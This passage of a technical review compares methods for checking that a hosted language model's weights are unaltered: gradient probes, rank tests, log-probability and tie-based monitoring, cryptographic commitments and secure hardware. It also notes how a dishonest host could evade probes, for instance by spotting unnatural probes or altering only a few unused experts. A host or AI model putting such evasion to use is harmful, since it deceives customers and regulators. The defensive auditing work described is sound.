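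The middle row suggests that choosing probes by gradient achieves little without a suitable rule. With a rule that looks only at the most likely token, the sensitive samples of He and colleagues did slightly worse than unoptimised prompts did under RESF's tests. This evidence is weak because Hu and colleagues do not explain how they adapted a method for adjusting pixels to produce text, and they give no false-positive rates for the adapted version. A clearer experiment would also run both RESF's own probes and unoptimised prompts under the most-likely-token rule.

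ESF's ability to detect changes must come mostly from its choice of probes. When a verifier reads one token, the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the two models' output distributions, whatever decision rule the verifier uses. If tampering shifts the probabilities on an ordinary prompt by a total variation distance of 0.02, even the best rule achieves a detection rate only two percentage points above its false-positive rate from one reply.

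Bai and colleagues detected 8-bit copies from one token 55% of the time, on average. Even if the false-positive rate was 11.2%, the highest they measured, the total variation distance between the original and 8-bit models' output distributions must have averaged at least 0.44 on their probes. No decision rule could produce such a large gap between the detection and false-positive rates on prompts where the two models nearly agree.

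ESF's only control prompts were natural text, so this comparison does not prove that the gradient score makes its probes sensitive. RESF's ablation is therefore the best evidence that the gradient itself helps, but it covers only one small model and one kind of training data.

B3IT shows that a verifier can find very sensitive prompts without a gradient. Its advantage over MET comes mostly from using prompts that are already close to a tie, and partly from reading only one token, which takes little compute. Nobody has compared gradient selection with repeated sampling on the same altered models, so it is still unknown whether a gradient selects better prompts.

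### Larger models and mixtures of experts

Many deployed models have far more than 8 billion parameters. No published study appears to have tested gradient-chosen probes on altered models with more than 10 billion parameters, or on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks called experts. The closest work from 2026 selects prompts in other ways. *API-TAIL* (2026) sends ordinary user prompts, takes one reply to each, fits a temperature to the whole batch and counts how many replies are still unusually improbable. Zeng and colleagues rank questions by how rewording affects the answers, in order to trace a model's origin.

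Model size alone may not make the probes less sensitive. In ESF's tests, the detection rate with a single probe showed no steady trend between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. For backdoors in the last three layers, the rate was highest on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, at 96%, and about 65% on the two 7-billion-parameter models. But five models from three families are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences between them.

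A probe of a mixture-of-experts model cannot reveal changes to experts that the model does not use while processing it, just as a probe of an image classifier cannot reveal changes to neurons that stay inactive. Suppose each layer has 128 experts and sends each token to eight of them, chosen more or less at random. A 20-token probe would then use about 72% of the experts in most layers, and five probes would use almost all of them. But in the last layer, only the final token of the prompt affects the first token of the reply, so each probe tests eight of the 128 experts there, and five probes test about 28% of them.

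Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model would still change many weights that every probe uses. But an attacker who altered only a few experts in the last layer could escape all five probes, however large their gradients were. To guard against this, the owner could record which experts each probe uses and choose a set that covers as many as possible, much as He and colleagues did with neurons. Covering all 128 experts in the last layer would take at least 16 probes.

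## When is another kind of check the better choice?

The gradient-optimised probes from Bai and colleagues and from Hu and colleagues look nothing like ordinary text. ESF's probes have an average perplexity of about 5.6 million and RESF's average 5,729, compared with about 20 for natural passages. A model that assigned every token in its vocabulary the same probability would give a perplexity of roughly 150,000, far below the ESF figure.

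Probes kept close to ordinary text miss more changes. Even with five such ESF probes, Bai and colleagues missed 6.6% of changes, compared with at most 0.8% in the main tests.

Bai and colleagues argue that unnatural probes are still useful because most cloud platforms look for harmful outputs and do not require inputs to be natural. That is reasonable if the owner suspects that the host is careless or has quantized the model without trying to hide it, but less reassuring if the host expects to be tested. Hoque and colleagues found that, for image classifiers, a host can distinguish ordinary inputs from probes built to be more sensitive, so probes alone cannot establish whether a dishonest host has changed the model.

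### Ordinary prompts and a trusted copy

The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the kind of prompts that people send anyway. The verifier needs a trusted local copy of the model, run with the same sampling settings as the host uses. The model's owner has such a copy, and a customer can have one if the weights are published.

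For each prompt, the verifier takes one reply from the host and many from the local copy. The local copy scores every reply. At each position, it ranks the whole vocabulary from most to least likely and finds the rank of the reply's token. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so a predictable reply scores low. The verifier then computes the percentile of the host's score among the local scores. If the host's reply scores higher than 83 of 100 local replies and ties with five, the verifier draws the percentile at random between 83 and 88.

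If the host runs the same model, its reply is one more draw from the same distribution, and its percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. Over $n$ prompts, the percentiles should be spread evenly. With five prompts, the sorted percentiles should lie near 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from this even spacing. To calculate it, the verifier writes the percentiles as fractions, squares each one's distance from its evenly spaced position, adds up the squares and adds $1/(12n)$.

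The verifier raises an alarm if an unaltered model would produce such a large value less than 5% of the time.

A quantized copy will usually choose tokens that the original ranks a little lower, which raises the percentiles. Suppose higher percentiles become steadily more common, so that the average rises from 50 to 57. The verifier would then need about 75 prompts for a 50% chance of detecting the change, and about 200 for a 90% chance. If only half the requests reached the altered copy, the average would rise half as much and the verifier would need about four times as many prompts.

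Ordinary prompts are weak probes when the verifier reads only the first token, but the rank-based test uses longer replies, and the KL divergence adds up over the tokens. If tampering causes an average divergence of 0.001 per token, a 30-token reply has a total divergence of 0.03. The best possible test would then need about 180 replies, compared with 5,400 if the verifier read only first tokens. The rank-based test needs more replies than the best possible test because it reduces each reply to a single score. It would also miss a change that only replaced some replies with others that have the same score.

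Zhu and colleagues compared their test with two others, including the statistical test used in Model Equality Testing, giving each the same number of queries. Theirs detected more changes in every setting tested: quantization, fine-tuning, full replacement and a hidden system prompt. A hidden system prompt doesn't alter the weights, so a failed test does not prove that the weights changed. A host that sampled at a higher temperature than the local copy would probably fail too, since its replies would be less predictable.

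### One token's log-probabilities

A verifier who can see log-probabilities needs neither a trusted copy nor a special prompt. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in return. They collect replies in two periods, average each token's log-probability within each period, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. They then shuffle the replies between the periods many times, recalculating the difference each time, to see how large it could be by chance. Ten replies per period were enough in their benchmark tests, and prompts of about 33 tokens raised the AUC by only about 0.01.

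In the three-token model, tampering moves the log-probabilities by 0.13, 0.27 and 0.07, a mean of 0.16. The best text-only test would need about 350 replies to detect this reliably. A test that uses log-probabilities would need only a few, as long as numerical noise moves the averages by much less than 0.16.

Chauvin and colleagues used the method to monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, spread over 29 endpoints and seven providers. Two of these appeared on both the free and paid versions of a service, so there may have been only 35 separate events. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year.

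The rate of suspected changes varied a lot between providers. Fireworks had nine in 4.1 endpoint-years, while OpenAI had none in 6.9. At the average rate, OpenAI would have had about six. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, but most of the endpoints served such models. Customers can't be sure that a particular host is still using a model's weights just because they are published.

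These figures do not measure how common tampering is. No provider confirmed a change, and the method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. It probably also missed many smaller changes, because the alarm rule required a mean difference above 1.0, which means that token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The tampering in the three-token model produced a difference of 0.16, so it would not have raised an alarm.

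Providers can also withdraw the access this method needs. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests made through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, though its own API still accepted them.

### Tied answers on live services

B3IT, which finds near-tied prompts by repeated sampling, needs only the text of the replies. Chauvin and colleagues looked for such prompts on 93 commercial endpoints and monitored 53 where they had found at least one. They tested each of those 53 once a day for 23 days.

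Eight endpoints showed a lasting change. One of the changes was the Mistral replacement that Together AI had listed in its public changelog for 29 January 2026. Two others affected DeepSeek-V3 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had announced a switch to a newer version of that model on 23 January, and these two hosts may have done the same, but this is only a guess.

The corroborated case shows that B3IT can detect a replacement on a live service. It provides little evidence about small changes, because the two Mistral models were very different. Eight changes in about 3.3 endpoint-years is a rate of 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. This does not show that changes had become more common, because the numbers are small and the two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules.

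At the average price of these endpoints, hourly monitoring with B3IT would cost 52 cents per endpoint per year. Finding the prompts and recording their answers cost less than half a cent, so B3IT is much easier to set up than RESF, whose probes take hours to make.

### Checking the computation itself

All these methods infer something about the weights from the replies. If the provider cooperates, a verifier can instead check the calculation that produced a reply. The provider first sends a commitment, a short code that binds it to the model's internal values for that reply. The verifier chooses what to check only after receiving the commitment. Any customer's request can serve as the test, so the verifier does not need unusual prompts.

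*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) builds the commitment from a polynomial $f$ that equals the model's internal values at agreed points. The provider publishes $g^{f(\tau)}$, where $g$ is a fixed element of a cryptographic group and $\tau$ is a secret number. A trusted setup publishes encoded powers of $\tau$, which let the provider calculate the commitment without knowing $\tau$.

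When the verifier asks for the value at a point $\omega$, the provider returns a number $y$ and an encoded version of the quotient

$$q(X) = \frac{f(X) - y}{X - \omega}.$$

Dividing $f(X) - y$ by $X - \omega$ leaves no remainder only if $y = f(\omega)$. For example, if $f(X) = X^2 + 1$, the value at 2 is 5, and dividing $X^2 - 4$ by $X - 2$ gives $X + 2$ with no remainder. If the provider claimed 6, it would have to divide $X^2 - 5$ by $X - 2$, which leaves a remainder of −1. The verifier can check the encoded quotient without seeing the rest of the polynomial. The full method uses polynomials in several variables, which are faster to compute for large models.

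This proof shows only that the provider has not changed its values since committing to them. The provider could still run the wrong model and commit to that model's values, so the verifier also picks some entries at random and recalculates them from their committed inputs and the genuine weights. The verifier needs the weights for this, but not a graphics card.

Suppose the host has altered a layer that the verifier checks with probability $p$, and a share $\rho$ of that layer's values are wrong by more than rounding error can explain. If the verifier samples $k$ values from the layer, the probability of detecting the change is at least about

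$$p\left[1 - (1-\rho)^k\right].$$

With $p = 0.5$, $\rho = 0.1$ and $k = 20$, this is 44% for one reply and 99% over eight independently checked replies.

The method detected 96% of the attacks in the comparison by Baser and colleagues. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that took 10.2 seconds to answer, it added 99 milliseconds of work for the provider (0.97% of the answering time) and 12 milliseconds for the verifier (0.12%). zkLLM, which proves every operation cryptographically, detected all the attacks but took 803 seconds to produce a proof. TOPLOC, which checks a summary of the last layer's values, detected 83%, and its verifier had to rerun the model using 71 GB of graphics memory.

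Baser and colleagues say that their method does not prove the whole calculation was correct. It can miss errors within the rounding tolerance and changes in layers that the verifier never checks. It also depends on an honest setup, because anyone who kept the secret number $\tau$ could forge proofs.

### Recalculating inside secure hardware

A customer of a closed model cannot recalculate anything, because the provider will not release the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTune, a system that does the recalculation on the provider's premises. It runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Through remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement identifying the program it is running, so the customer can confirm that it is the agreed checking program.

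The provider publishes a hash of the model's weights and divides the layers into blocks. For each reply, it records the values that pass from one block to the next and sends the customer their hashes. The customer later picks a block to check. The secure hardware loads that block's weights, compares their hash with the published one, repeats the calculation and reports only whether the results match.

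The main difficulty with hardware attestation is that a large model does not fit in a processor's protected memory. Loading one block at a time avoids this. Even for ViT-Large, a small image model, training entirely inside secure hardware took 211 seconds instead of 7.

AFTune has more overhead than TensorCommitments, although its published figures are for fine-tuning, which it can also check. With evidence recording, fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took 18% to 36% longer, depending on the block size. The evidence took up 131 to 201 GB for every 2,048 training examples, and checking one block took 21 to 76 seconds.

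Checking any one block will reveal that a host has replaced the whole model, but a smaller change takes more checks. Dividing the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B into blocks of four gives eight blocks, and a change to the last three layers affects only one of them. Checking one random block of a single reply would detect that change 12.5% of the time, and a 99% chance of detection would take 35 such checks. A customer could instead check all eight blocks of one reply.

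Jin and colleagues found that 16-bit arithmetic produces rounding errors too large for reliable checks of replies, and they recommend at least 32 bits. Many hosts serve models in 16 bits, so switching would roughly double the memory their weights need. The scheme also fails if somebody breaks the secure hardware.

A mismatched hash gives the customer direct evidence that the weights differ from the agreed ones, which no method based on replies alone can provide. The check also tolerates rounding differences, so an honest provider can change processors without failing it, whereas near-tied probes may raise a false alarm.

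### Which check to use

| Check | What the verifier needs | What the provider must do | Reported cost | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-chosen probes | the weights, to make the probes | nothing extra | 8 hours on two processors for 100 RESF probes | the replies differ from the original's |
| Rank-based test | a trusted local copy | nothing extra | one query per prompt, plus many local replies | the replies differ from the original's |
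| Log-probability tracking | log-probabilities | return them | 14 cents a year for hourly tests | the service has changed since an earlier date |
| B3IT | reply text | nothing extra | 52 cents a year for hourly tests of cheap endpoints | the service has changed since an earlier date |
| TensorCommitments | the weights, but no graphics card | commit to each reply's internal values | about 1% of answering time | a checked calculation was wrong |
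| AFTune | a hash of the agreed weights | record values and run secure hardware | 18% to 36% of training time for an 8-billion-parameter model | the weights or a checked calculation were wrong |

An owner with the weights should choose a check according to how much they trust the host. Gradient-chosen probes suit an owner who can send only a few queries and is mainly worried about mistakes or undisclosed quantization. They also let the owner check on the first day whether the host loaded the right model, which B3IT does not. If the host may be trying to hide a change, the rank-based test is a better choice because its prompts look ordinary. An owner who gets log-probabilities can compare them with those of a local copy, after measuring how much they change with different hardware. If a lot depends on the answer, the owner should use the hosting contract to require a commitment to each reply.

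A customer without the weights should use log-probability tracking if the endpoint supports it, and B3IT if it doesn't. Either is cheap enough to run every hour. The customer should record the first answers as early as possible, since neither method can show that the model was genuine when tracking began. If the weights are public, the customer can download them and check the initial model with the rank-based test, though running the largest open models locally is expensive. With a closed model, the customer depends on the provider to offer something like AFTune.

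Chauvin and colleagues point out in their log-probability study that regulators assess a model once and then assume that the API keeps serving it. A regulator with inspection rights could hash the weights on the serving machines during a visit and record the endpoint's log-probabilities on the same day. Tracking those log-probabilities hourly from outside would then show when another visit was needed.

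The hash still would not show which weights produced the public's replies. To check this, the regulator could require the provider to commit to every reply before the regulator picks a random sample to check. TensorCommitments would suit a regulator who is allowed to hold a copy of the weights, while AFTune would suit one who has to leave them with the provider.
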